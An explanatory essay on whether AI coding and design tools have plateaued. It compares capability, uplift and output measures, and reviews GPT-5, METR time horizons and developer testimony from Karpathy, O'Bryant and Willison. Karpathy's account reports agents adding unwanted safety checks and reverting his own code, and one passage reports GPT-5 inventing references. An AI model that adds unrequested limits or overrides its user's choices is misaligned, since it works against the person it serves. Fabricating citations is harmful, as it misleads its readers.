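# Has AI progress in software and design tools become incremental?

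## What the claim says and how it could be tested

AI tools for software and design write code, build web pages or draw up designs from a user's instructions. Most run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text. The companies that make these models release new versions several times a year. Some developers, designers and commentators hold that progress has become incremental, meaning that new versions only improve what the tools already did. On this view, each version writes slightly better code, or writes it faster or more cheaply, but doesn't let the tools solve new kinds of problems.

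In *Is AI Progress Stalling?*, the economist Arnold Kling writes that he does nothing with AI that he "could not have done two years ago". By contrast, he recalls that when he ran a commercial website between 1994 and 1999, every few months a new tool, such as cookies or JavaScript, let sites do something new. But Kling also admits that he has no mathematics problems to solve and no pressing coding project, so he gives the new models few difficult tasks. In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued more broadly in August 2025 that the industry's newer training methods can yield "incrementally better products", without the large leaps of earlier years. Kling's claim is about his own use of the tools and Newport's is about the technology, so either could be right while the other is wrong.

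### Models and tools

Newport explains that a company makes a model in two stages. In pretraining, it trains the model on an enormous body of text. In post-training, it refines the model to do better on particular kinds of task. A release is when the company names the finished version and makes it available, in its own apps and often in products that other firms build on the model.

Users rarely deal with a model directly. They work through ordinary software, which engineers call the harness, that passes the model files, runs the commands it requests and returns the results. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) treats the harness as a separate layer that governs how a coding tool behaves. A tool can therefore improve while its model stays the same, and a stronger model can give disappointing results in a clumsy harness. Someone who reports that "the new model" changed nothing, or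 everything, may be describing the effect of the model or of the harness.

*The Design Space of LLM-Based AI Coding Assistants* (Lau and Guo, 2025) examined 90 systems and found that their interfaces had passed through three eras. Autocomplete dominated 2021 and 2022, with tools such as GitHub Copilot suggesting the next lines while the programmer typed. Chat assistants took over in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. With these, the user asks for code or an explanation in plain words, then usually copies the answer into the right file. From 2024 the field moved toward coding agents, which take a task, read the project's files, edit several of them, run the program, read the error messages and try again.

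Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, distinguish agents from older tools by who executes the work. Autocomplete and chat propose text that the developer must read, place and run, whereas agents operate the computer while the developer specifies the job and checks the result. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, further divide agents by how they are supervised. Some work step by step while the developer watches. Others work alone and then submit a pull request, a set of proposed changes for someone to review. The same product can often do both.

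AI design tools overlap with coding tools. Lau and Guo describe products, such as Lovable and Vercel v0, that turn a written prompt, a screenshot or a mockup from the design program Figma into a working web application. Engineers' tools usually run in the code editor or the command line, but Lau (2025) notes that these products run in a browser. Designers often want them to produce a prototype that colleagues can click through before anyone builds the real product. Other design tools generate images, three-dimensional objects for games, or parts for manufacture.

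### Capability, uplift and final output

People who say that progress has stalled may mean that any of three quantities has stopped growing. Capability is what a model can do in tests on set tasks. Uplift is how much faster or more valuable a person's work becomes with AI. Final output is the software or designs that people finish, release and use, as opposed to the code and drafts they produce along the way. A plateau is a lasting slowdown in gains, and the word means little unless the writer says which quantity has slowed.

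A hypothetical company of five makes appointment software for hospitals. In January its coding agent can fix three in ten of the bugs that customers report. By December a new model can fix nine in ten, and it can also build whole screens that the January model could not attempt. But the hospitals accept only one update a quarter, because their staff must check every change for safety and have time for about twenty changes per update. The company ships four updates of twenty changes this year and four more next year. Capability on the company's own test has tripled, but final output has not changed, because the safety check is a bottleneck, a stage of work that limits the whole process. The programmers may well finish their work faster, but patients do not benefit from that uplift in speed.

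Output can also rise after capability stops improving. Marginal Revolution's *How to think about AI progress* (2025) points out that the best models already give near-perfect answers to a wide range of queries. Those answers will not get much better, but firms can still build them into services that make better use of them. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* also treats how fast capability improves and how widely AI is adopted as separate uncertainties.

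Uplift is the hardest of the three to define, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compares three ways of calculating it in a note on task substitution. Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster a person can now do the work they did before AI. Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer the person's current work would have taken before AI. Uplift in value is how much more value the person produces in the same time.

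METR's example is an engineer with an eight-hour day who writes four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still gives half the day to each, so now writes four documents and eight pull requests. The old workload took eight hours and would now take six, an uplift of 33%. The new workload takes eight hours and would have taken twelve without AI, an uplift of 50%. The gain in value lies between the two. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%. The gaps between the three figures widen as the speedup grows. If a pull request had taken five hours before AI and one hour after it, the uplift would be 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks.

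This ordering depends on people choosing tasks well and knowing where AI helps them, and METR warns that the ordering could reverse in practice. Still, two people can honestly report very different uplift from the same tool just because one is thinking of the old workload and the other of the new one.

Final output can also be measured at several levels, of which lines of code are the lowest. In the scheme of Demirer and colleagues, lines of code make up files, files make up commits (saved bundles of related changes), commits make up pull requests, pull requests make up projects, and projects lead to releases. The level after that is whether anybody uses the released software.

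### Incremental, transformative and new

Incremental progress makes work the tools could already do faster, cheaper or more reliable. Transformative progress, as used here, greatly changes how much useful work people finish or makes it practical to use the tools in new problem areas, meaning new kinds of task such as fixing bugs or modelling 3D objects. This is far less than an economy-wide revolution.

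Incremental gains can add up to a transformative one. The developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that small improvements in two models from late 2025 had tipped "across an invisible capability line", opening up much harder coding problems. For example, suppose a job has twenty steps, every step must succeed, and the tool cannot repair its mistakes. At 90% reliability per step, the whole job succeeds about 12% of the time. At 99%, it succeeds about 82% of the time. A small improvement on each step can therefore produce a tool that a person might rely on for the whole job. There can also be a threshold in how much effort a tool must save before someone uses it. In Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), published in *Formal Uplift*, one of the two economists recalls taking up personal app-building only when a model could produce a working app from a single request, because earlier savings in effort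 had not been enough.

"New" is the more slippery word. The OECD, in its manual on measuring innovation, faces the same trouble with firms, and suggests asking whether an innovation is new to the firm, new to its market or new to the world. AI needs a similar division:

- A problem area is new to AI when people could already do the work and earlier models could not.
- It is new to a user when this particular person could not do the work before, whatever others could do.
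- It is new to everyone when nobody could do it, with or without AI.

Whether an agent that builds a complete accounting package does something new depends on whom it has to be new to. It is not new to everyone, because people have built accounting packages for decades. It is new to AI if earlier models failed at the job. It is also new to a shopkeeper who cannot program, while for a professional developer it is probably just quicker. A critic who counts only things new to everyone is using a standard that few tools of any sort would meet. That standard is also hard to check, since the OECD observes that firms find it difficult to say whether they have a world first.

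Kling's complaint belongs to the user sense. Someone with no hard tasks to do could keep reporting no change through almost any amount of progress in capability. Quispe and Xu describe the opposite case, a Python programmer who ships a project in Rust, an unfamiliar language, by directing and checking an agent. They call this "a production frontier, not a skill frontier". She still cannot write Rust unaided, and plenty of Rust code already existed, but she can now deliver work that she couldn't before.

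Such work may not be worth much. Cunningham and Whitfill use the term "Cadillac tasks" for jobs that a person would never have done without AI because they took too long, but now does often because AI makes them quick. Time saved on these tasks can overstate the gain in value by an arbitrarily large factor. They argue that if the person did almost none of this work before, that is itself evidence that its value was low relative to the time it would have taken. The argument is good, but work can be worth less than the time it takes and still be valuable. For example, a person might have skipped a year-long project because it was worth only eleven months of their time.

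The answer also depends on how finely one divides tasks. If programming is a single area, AI entered it by 2021 at the latest, so no later model can open it and the claim is true by definition. If programming is split into fifty areas, almost any release will open one of them. Two well-known tests, HumanEval and SWE-bench, would both count as programming on a coarse list, but the University of Virginia's *Module* on coding agents describes the step between them as a jump from "function synthesis to software engineering". In HumanEval, the model writes one self-contained function. In SWE-bench, it is given an existing project and a reported bug, and must find the right file and fix it without breaking anything else.

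There is no neutral list of tasks to use. METR notes that economics has no standard way of dividing work into tasks, and that broad categories can mislead. An occupational database may group translating a paragraph into French with rewriting legal documents in another language, but a fivefold speedup on the paragraph would not necessarily carry over to the documents. The practical solution is to write the list before looking at the results, dividing the work roughly where workers would recognise different jobs, and not change it afterwards.

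### What would count for and against each version

| Version of the claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability has stopped growing | Successive models score about the same on fresh tasks that leave room to improve | New models complete tasks, or lengths of task, that earlier models failed |
| Uplift has stopped growing | Repeated trials with similar people and tasks show the same gain from AI | The gain rises from one trial to the next, in value as well as speed |
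| Final output has stopped growing | Releases and use stay level while better tools spread | People release more finished work, and others use it, beyond the earlier trend |
| No area is new to AI | Older models could already do every listed job that the new ones can | Older models fail at a listed job, in the same harness, that new ones do dependably |
| No area is new to users | People use AI for the same range of jobs as before | People finish kinds of work that they could not finish before |
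| No area is new to everyone | Every AI result has a human precedent | A tool yields a kind of software or design that nobody could make before |

Flat test scores support the capability version of the claim only if models could still score higher, since a model that already answers every question correctly cannot improve. One way around this is to track a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

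Each kind of evidence suits some rows of the table better than others. METR (2026), a report on a survey of technical workers, reviews their weaknesses. Benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, are easy to rerun, but they favour work that is easy to mark and may overstate a model's ability in real settings. Randomised trials give the most careful estimates of uplift but are expensive. Records of how people use the tools cover huge numbers of people but suffer from selection effects, which are distortions that arise when the people or tasks studied differ from the rest. Surveys are cheap and can ask about almost anything, including value, but respondents struggle to estimate what they would have done without AI. They may also report speed when asked about value. METR gives the example of a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard that would once have taken far longer but does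 not matter much to the project.

Dates matter for every row about growth. A trial that finds little uplift in one month measures a level, so it can't show whether that level "has stopped growing". At least two comparable measurements are needed to show growth, and at least three to show that it has slowed.

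## The GPT-5 release of August 2025

Many commentators took OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 as proof that AI had reached a plateau. People had begun talking about a plateau in November 2024, when reporters learned that an earlier OpenAI model had fallen short of the company's hopes.

### The "wall" reports and Orion

AI companies had planned for years around scaling laws. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* explains that these laws combine an observation, that language models improve as their size, training data and computing power increase, with a prediction that this will continue. In November 2024 three news organisations reported that the returns from scaling were shrinking. The Information wrote that Orion, which OpenAI was training as its next flagship, had improved on the previous flagship by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. One employee said that Orion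 handled language better but might not beat older models at coding. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start a rival company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Bloomberg then reported that Google's next Gemini model was below internal expectations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was late.

*Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reports that staff had seen Orion match GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training, so they had some reason to expect more from the rest. One explanation for the limited gains was that the companies had already used most of the good text on the web, and AI-written text had not made up for the shortage.

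Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that "There is no wall". He had an interest in saying so, but OpenAI did have a second route to better models. In September it had released o1, its first reasoning model. Such models use extra computing power to work through each question at length before answering. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, said that letting a poker bot think for 20 seconds about a hand had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker is a narrow case, but it shows how the reports could be right about pretraining and still be a poor guide to how capable the models would be in a year.

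*Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Lovely, 2025) made this point in TIME in January. In June 2023 the best model had barely beaten chance on the hardest of a set of PhD-level science questions. By September 2024 o1 outscored human experts, and in December OpenAI announced o3, which did better still. The top score on SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing test, had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Lovely credited much of the progress in coding to better software around the models (the harness). Most people noticed none of this because they don't do graduate science or repair large programs, whereas anyone can see a chatbot miscount the letters in "strawberry". Lovely also conceded, as later arguments often did not, that the year's gains might not add up to a leap as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and that there might never be another that big.

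OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 under the more modest name GPT-4.5. Willison noted that it was available as a "research preview" to developers and to customers paying $200 a month.

### Ruthenis's "A Bear Case"

A few days later, on 5 March, *A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025) set out the plateau argument in enough detail to check. Thane Ruthenis writes on LessWrong, a forum where many AI researchers discuss their field. He thought language models could not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work that people can. But he expected them to become very useful tools, so his case leaves room for a good deal of incremental progress.

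He began with pretraining. He thought larger models would keep improving, but in ways that had less and less to do with general intelligence. His example was GPT-4.5, which he found subtly better than GPT-4, mostly at writing and emotional intelligence. He granted in a footnote that it had slightly exceeded his expectations.

Reinforcement learning, the method behind the reasoning models, came next. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever worked. The method suits verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly, for example by running tests. It is much less suited to judgment tasks, such as choosing what to build, because people have to assess the result or wait to see how it turns out. Ruthenis expected reinforcement learning to make models reliable at particular tasks in fixed settings, but expected the gains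 to carry over to very little else.

Ruthenis thought polish explained much of why each new model felt smarter. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in early 2025, users reported that it "feels much smarter", but he suspected that the company had only given it a better personality. He had made the same mistake with Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that writes reports from web sources. Its summaries impressed him until he examined their content more closely. He also thought that people do more of the work than they realise. Someone brainstorming with a chatbot picks out the good ideas and ignores the rest, then credits the chatbot with good judgment.

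Finally, he pictured the models' abilities as scattered points, meaning the problems whose solutions appear in the training data and close neighbours of those problems. In this picture, a newer model covers more points and so is useful for somewhat more tasks, but it would still go wrong on long jobs. He wrote that "Software agents break down once the codebase becomes complex enough". He discounted METR's measurements for a related reason, because its test tasks were tidier than real work.

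Ruthenis did count some gains as real. He accepted that models were getting better at set tasks, and he called Deep Research a useful new way to get an overview of a subject, far better than a Google search. His predictions included these:

- GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4, and later models would bring only small comforts and "meaningless benchmark jumps".
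- Reinforcement learning would not carry over in any important way beyond tasks that are easy to verify.
- By the end of 2025 the evidence would leave little room for more optimistic views of language models.
- In the 2030s people would use language models widely, but as tools, and no model would work as an independent engineer.

Some of his other forecasts could hardly be proved wrong. He mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025, but he added that it might take years. He also said that if AI solved mathematics, which he doubted, he could not estimate the consequences and his other predictions might no longer hold. AI's results in mathematics during 2026 have made this exception relevant.

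### How people received GPT-5

Newport recalls that many people hoped GPT-5 would bring a leap like those of GPT-3 and GPT-4, and that technology executives had encouraged that hope. Reviewers found it slightly better than older models for some purposes and worse for others. One early reviewer on YouTube concluded that it "was hard to complain about". The AI critic Gary Marcus, who had for years predicted a letdown, called it "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". Within days, more than 4,000 ChatGPT users had signed a petition asking OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o.

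The petition is weak evidence that capability has plateaued. If a pleasant personality can make a model seem smarter than it is, as Ruthenis argued, then a less pleasant one can make a stronger model seem worse. The signatories knew which model they preferred, but probably few of them were comparing how well the two models repaired software.

People were also using different versions of GPT-5. A participant in a LessWrong discussion started by the user tdko explained that in ChatGPT the name covered one version that reasoned at length and one that did not, with a router choosing between them. A user who typed a casual question might never have seen the stronger reasoning version. Even that version failed a commenter on Newport's post, who had a PhD in a very narrow field and gave it a puzzle from work. It replied with confident nonsense, then invented references, attributing work to the commenter.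 The commenter had good reason to report no useful progress in that field, even if programming was different.

Newport's explanation was that the gains now came from a different source. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had made large leaps because they were bigger than earlier models and were pretrained on more text. When that approach began to yield smaller gains, the companies turned to post-training in the autumn of 2024. He compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up, and said that since GPT-4 the industry had been tuning the cars it already had. In his view, the tuning raised scores on particular benchmarks without making the models much more useful. Marcus told him that few companies were saying the 2025 models were much more useful to them than the 2024 ones.

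*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) is an assessment by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In the LessWrong discussion of it, one participant suggested that GPT-5 probably did not use a much better pretrained model. If so, OpenAI seems to have expected more from reinforcement learning than from a larger model. GPT-5 would also not have tested what a far larger model could do, so its reception would be weak evidence about that.

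Newport's conclusion is less secure because it also assumes that tuning can't improve a model very much. The comparison with cars relies on a limit of this kind, since tuning can't turn a sedan into a lorry. In August 2025 nobody knew whether language models had a similar limit. Greenblatt thought it plausible that reinforcement learning would give shrinking returns unless the pretrained model also improved, but companies had not been scaling up reinforcement learning for long enough to tell.

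### What METR measured

METR's findings differed from the reviews. Using its software and research tasks, METR put GPT-5's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, at 2 hours 17 minutes. tdko compared this with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous record holder, Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was 25 minutes, up from 20.

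OpenAI had released o3 in April, so the 50% figure rose by about half in under four months. At that pace it would double roughly every six and a half months, close to the seven-month doubling that METR had found for 2019 to 2025, so on this measure GPT-5 continued an existing trend of rapid growth. But METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 ran from about 1 hour to 4.5 hours and overlapped the one for o3, so these two models alone could not show whether progress had slowed. The wider record was more informative. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) suggested that AI's ability to work by itself might have grown even faster than the long-term trend. Redwood Research likewise put 2025 on or somewhat above the trend, and took this as evidence that progress had not begun to level off soon after GPT-4.

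The GPT-5 result that disappointed the public was close to what an informed forecaster had predicted. According to a reply in tdko's discussion, Greenblatt had forecast before the release that the model's horizon would be 15 minutes short of double o3's, or about 2 hours 49 minutes. GPT-5 fell half an hour short of that, a small gap compared with METR's margin of error.

GPT-5 did count against the boldest forecasts. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI progress speeding up sharply within two years. Its graph showed the 80% time horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025. tdko expected GPT-5 to be the biggest release of the year and could not see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon by then. Someone who worked on the scenario's forecasting model replied that the graph was a simplified version of the model, but agreed that progress seemed slower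 than in the scenario.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) measured GPT-5 and o3 again in January 2026 on a larger set of tasks, with twice as many long ones. The estimate for GPT-5 rose to 3 hours 34 minutes and the estimate for o3 to 2 hours 1 minute. GPT-5's estimate was now more than three-quarters higher than o3's, instead of half higher, so the August figures had, if anything, understated the improvement.

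### Opus 4.5 and Karpathy's change of view

In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for coding agents. METR gave it a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and, in a risk assessment, called it an "incremental improvement" that was on trend. Later that month, three and a half months after GPT-5 came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. METR put its time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, more than double GPT-5's original figure.

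The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, because METR had too few long tasks to set a firm upper limit. In a METR (2026) note on the method's weaknesses, one of its researchers admitted they had no idea whether the true figure was nearer 3.5 hours or 6.5. The January re-measurement gave 5 hours 20 minutes, with an upper limit of about 12 hours.

At an 80% success rate, however, Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* noted. tdko had been wrong to expect nothing bigger than GPT-5 that year but right that the 80% horizon would stay far below the scenario's four hours. The 27-minute figure also needs some caution because METR derives the 50% and 80% figures from a single fitted curve, so a model that gets better at the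 hardest tasks can end up with a lower 80% figure even if it is no less dependable on easy ones.

The best-known change of mind came from Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI team member who later led AI at Tesla. In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why he expected a "decade of agents" when others were announcing the year of agents. Karpathy said that he used coding agents daily and found them "extremely impressive", but that as a replacement for an employee or an intern, "they just don't work". He said they could not remember what someone had told them or operate a computer well enough, and guessed that fixing such problems would take about ten years.

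Karpathy had just finished nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that covers every step of building a small version of ChatGPT. Agents had been little help with it. For example, he had written his own routine for keeping eight processors in step during training, and the models kept trying to put back the standard one. They also added safety checks that he didn't want and used outdated functions. He judged them "not net useful". He let agents write a routine report, and they helped him rewrite one component in Rust, a language he barely knew, because he had tests to catch mistakes. For most of his work he preferred autocomplete.

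By January 2026, Karpathy was working quite differently. In The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he reports writing about 80% of his code by hand in November and leaving about 80% of it to agents in December. He called this the biggest change in how he worked in roughly two decades of programming. Agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence", he wrote, though they still made errors like those of "a slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev". They built on wrong assumptions without asking, and might write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. The main benefit for him was being able to do new kinds of work, rather than speed. He could take on projects that had not been worth the effort before, and work on code he had not known enough to touch.

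Karpathy is one programmer, and an unusually skilled one, but his testimony carries some weight because he had stated his doubts publicly only three months earlier. A writer for Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* also changed position after using Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, having never before accepted that existing AI would transform much even if development stopped.

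The reversal was narrower than it sounded. In a February post that Willison quotes, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", but he was already using them every day and praising them in October. His October complaint was mainly about agents as employees, while his January report was about writing code. The two are compatible because an agent can do most of a programmer's typing and still be unable to do an employee's job.

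### Which parts of the plateau argument failed

The claim that capability had stalled proved wrong within four months, as did Ruthenis's expectation that more optimistic views would fade by the end of the year. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many experts began predicting in early 2026 that an intelligence explosion, a runaway improvement of AI by AI, was imminent. They may be wrong. The same article describes opinion swinging noisily from gloom to excitement while AI itself became a little more useful every month.

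His forecast for GPT-5 itself was more accurate. Reviewers found a modest improvement, as he had predicted, and he had foreseen that OpenAI would give the name to a combination of its existing products instead of a vastly larger model. But he took modest releases as a sign that agents would keep failing on complex code, and within months an expert who had seen agents fail on an unusual codebase was delegating most of his programming to them. Several unremarkable improvements had together changed what the expert could use agents for, much as Willison describes with his "invisible capability line".

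Newport was wrong to infer that tuning would bring only small gains. In a December 2025 review of the year, quoted by Willison, Karpathy named reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks as the major new stage of training. He credited it with teaching models to break problems into steps and to go back when a step fails. A coding agent needs both skills for a long job. The kind of training that Newport expected to yield only better products therefore probably helped coding agents cross Karpathy's threshold, although improved harnesses may have helped too.

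The point about verification still held in April 2026, when Karpathy observed that OpenAI's free voice mode would fumble very simple questions while its best coding model could spend an hour reorganising an entire codebase. He gave two reasons, which Willison also quotes. Reinforcement learning works well on code because code comes with tests that a program can run, and the companies put more of their staff on code because businesses pay more for it. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel was still moderately pessimistic about the short term for a related reason. Companies were training models on one skill after another, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel, which he thought would be pointless if the models were about to learn on the job as people do.

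This limit matters less for programming than Ruthenis's argument implied, because so much of programming is verifiable. It matters more for deciding which program to write or judging whether a design is good. None of these events shows whether Marcus was right that companies did not find the newer models much more useful. He was talking about uplift, while METR's time horizons measure capability.

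## Developers' reports of diminishing returns and of sudden gains in 2026

Developers who use AI every day can report whether a better model changed their work, which METR's time horizons don't measure. In 2026 their reports conflicted. In July the software developer Jacob O'Bryant argued that models had already made the improvement that mattered most to programmers. In November Simon Willison counted three leaps in twelve months and wondered whether he was seeing a fourth.

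### O'Bryant's staircase

In *2x, not 10x*, O'Bryant (2026) hypothesizes that more developers adopted AI in 2026 largely because models had become reliable enough to work in a feedback loop. For example, a developer asks an agent to make a button, then click it to check that it works. The agent writes some code, tests it, finds what is wrong and tries again. This succeeds only if each attempt makes real progress and the agent can tell when a person would agree that the button works. Now that models can do both reliably, O'Bryant expects further improvements to raise productivity much less than earlier ones did.

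He compares this to climbing stairs. A person has to be tall enough to climb one step at a time, but being tall enough to take two or three at once matters much less.

O'Bryant calls the result life-changing, and "maybe even a 2x improvement". But he finds that models still aren't good enough to help him decide whether some code could be structured more maintainably, or whether its documentation includes the right information and leaves out the rest. Both questions require judgment, and no automatic test can settle them. So he uses models mainly for a rough draft, which he reworks heavily, and he doesn't let them write comments or documentation. He writes that a working version used to mean a task was 80% done, and now it means more like 20%.

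His rough figures imply, though he doesn't say so, that AI would have to shorten revision as well as drafting to reach a 10x speedup. For example, a task might once have taken ten hours, eight to get the code working and two to finish it. If AI doubles his speed, the task takes five hours, and if getting the code working is only 20% of that, he spends one hour on it and four on revision. The draft comes eight times faster, but revision takes twice as long as before. Even if a model produced the same draft instantly, the task would still take four hours, a total speedup of 2.5x.

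*Let's talk about LLMs* derives a similar limit from *No Silver Bullet*, a 1986 essay by the computer scientist Fred Brooks. Brooks divided the difficulty of programming into an essential part, such as working out what the software must do, and an accidental part, such as dealing with languages and tools. Removing all the accidental difficulty would make programmers ten times as productive only if it accounted for at least 90% of the total. According to the later essay, even a doubling is probably no longer possible in many mature kinds of programming. This reasoning assumes that AI does not reduce the essential difficulty.

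O'Bryant anticipates the reply that models improved enormously in the past year and may well learn to write maintainable code in the next. He answers, "Being able to climb up a tall staircase doesn't mean you can swim." This is a fair warning, and close to Ruthenis's point that training on verifiable tasks may not carry over to others, but it isn't evidence that models have stopped improving at judgment.

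He expects most of the coming gains to come from developers reorganising their work around the models they already have. He has gone from using AI as a better search engine, to asking for code in a chat, to writing a specification of the result he wants. He also uses sandboxes, sealed-off environments where an agent can work safely, so he no longer has to grant it permission every 30 seconds. If he is right, developers could keep gaining more from AI even if the models stopped improving. He also leaves open the possibility that better testing might one day make it safe to rely on code that nobody has read, which could bring a tenfold gain.

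### Willison's inflection points

Willison's account of the same period, in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), also centers on reliability. Before November 2025, he did not use Claude Code every day, because he had to correct it so often that it didn't clearly speed him up. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model he used in Claude Code whose results were generally right by default. In a May talk, *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), he said coding agents had gone from "often-work to mostly-work". He and O'Bryant are probably describing the same threshold.

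They differ over what came next. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Three days later the US government placed it under export controls, and Willison did not regain access until 1 July. He considers it the first of the "Fable class" models, which can solve a problem by brute force if given a goal and the necessary tools. For example, he gave Claude Opus 5.5 and then Fable 5.2 access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and they located a mysterious beep to within about 40 centimetres. He puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same class and now expects any leading model to be this capable. The third leap he reports, in the autumn, was in 3D modelling and games.

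O'Bryant's essay, published on 25 July, does not name the models he used. He could have used Fable 5 for a few weeks at most, so his 2x estimate probably reflects the models of the previous winter and spring more than Fable 5.

Willison's notes from the time make the November leap look less sudden than he remembers. In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, published the day Anthropic released the model, Willison (2025) described a weekend with a preview of it. Opus 4.5 had done most of the work on a large revision of his database tool sqlite-utils, changing 39 files in two days. When the preview expired on Sunday evening, before the work was finished, he went back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and "kept on working at the same pace". He thought Opus 4.5 was excellent, but he couldn't name a task that it could do and Sonnet 4.5 couldn't. He used to keep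 a collection of tasks just beyond the best models, but models had since solved them one by one.

A year later he recalled the models before Opus 4.5 as too unreliable to clearly speed him up. Hindsight may have exaggerated the contrast. Two days on a familiar project may also have been too short to reveal it, and he said in his May talk that the improvement had taken a little while to become clear. Either way, an expert did not notice a change on release day that he later called consequential, so a first impression that a new model is incremental deserves little weight.

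Enthusiasm can also mislead. Over the winter holidays, Willison began several wildly ambitious projects, including a version of JavaScript written in Python. He admits that nobody needed a "buggy, slow, insecure half-baked implementation" of the language, and he has since retired quite a few of the other projects. The models had become more capable, but in these cases they didn't produce software that anyone used. Willison rarely makes large claims, however. In *No, AI is not Making Engineers 10x as Productive*, Willison (2025) estimated that AI made him two to five times as productive at typing code, which he called a small part of his job.

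By November 2026 Simon Willison could not decide whether Fable 5.2 was a new inflection point or "just another incremental improvement". In three weeks he had used it to publish eight releases of his open-source tools Datasette and LLM and to solve problems he had been putting off for years. He thought that if it was a leap, the leap was in Fable's ability to build any software he could imagine and clearly describe.

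He also wrote that the model's taste seemed to match his own almost exactly. This matters for O'Bryant's hypothesis because deciding how to structure code is partly a matter of taste. The comment is only one developer's impression after a few weeks, and METR has found in trials that developers can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. But if many developers said the same about maintainable code, O'Bryant's expectation would be wrong.

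### How the length of a job changes what its user sees

In *AI #195*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) called Fable 5.2 "the new bazooka" for people's hardest and most complex tasks. People with easier tasks may hardly notice such a model.

A model that can't repair its mistakes finishes a 20-step job only if every step succeeds. If its reliability per step rises from 95% to 99%, the share of these jobs it finishes rises from 36% (0.95 to the 20th power) to 82%. Someone who gives it ten such jobs a week would go from between three and four finished jobs to about eight. A user whose jobs have only two steps would see the success rate rise from 90% to 98%. With ten jobs a week, that user's failures would drop from about one a week to about one every five weeks, which is easy to miss.

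| Steps in the job | Jobs finished at 95% per step | At 99% | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

The next improvement, from 99% to 99.9%, would be a large gain for someone with 100-step jobs, a smaller but still useful one for someone with 20-step jobs, and barely noticeable to someone with two-step jobs.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a job a model can do from how reliably it completes each step. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the model can complete a job of ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps with a success rate of *s*. For a success rate of 50%, the job can be about 14 steps long at 95% reliability per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. The last improvement, of less than one percentage point, makes the job ten times longer. Scores on a benchmark of short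 tasks would therefore seem to plateau as they approached 100%, even while the model became able to finish much longer jobs.

They also ran an experiment in which the models needed no planning and no outside knowledge. Each model received a list of words, each with a number, and had to look up a series of words and keep a running total of their numbers. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of one group fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Reasoning helped a great deal. In a test of how many steps a model could carry out in a single turn, the reasoning version of GPT-5 managed more than 2,100, while Claude 4 Sonnet came next with 432. Reviewers had found the same GPT-5 only modestly better than older models. But adding up numbers is far simpler than programming, so the size of the gap may not carry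 over.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with agents. Each agent had to follow a hidden chain, inspecting one link to learn where the next one was. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time on chains of two steps. On chains of eight, Haiku always failed and Qwen succeeded 87% of the time. A user with two-step jobs would have seen no difference between the models. All nine models in the experiment were old or small by 2026 standards, so their failures on longer chains are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

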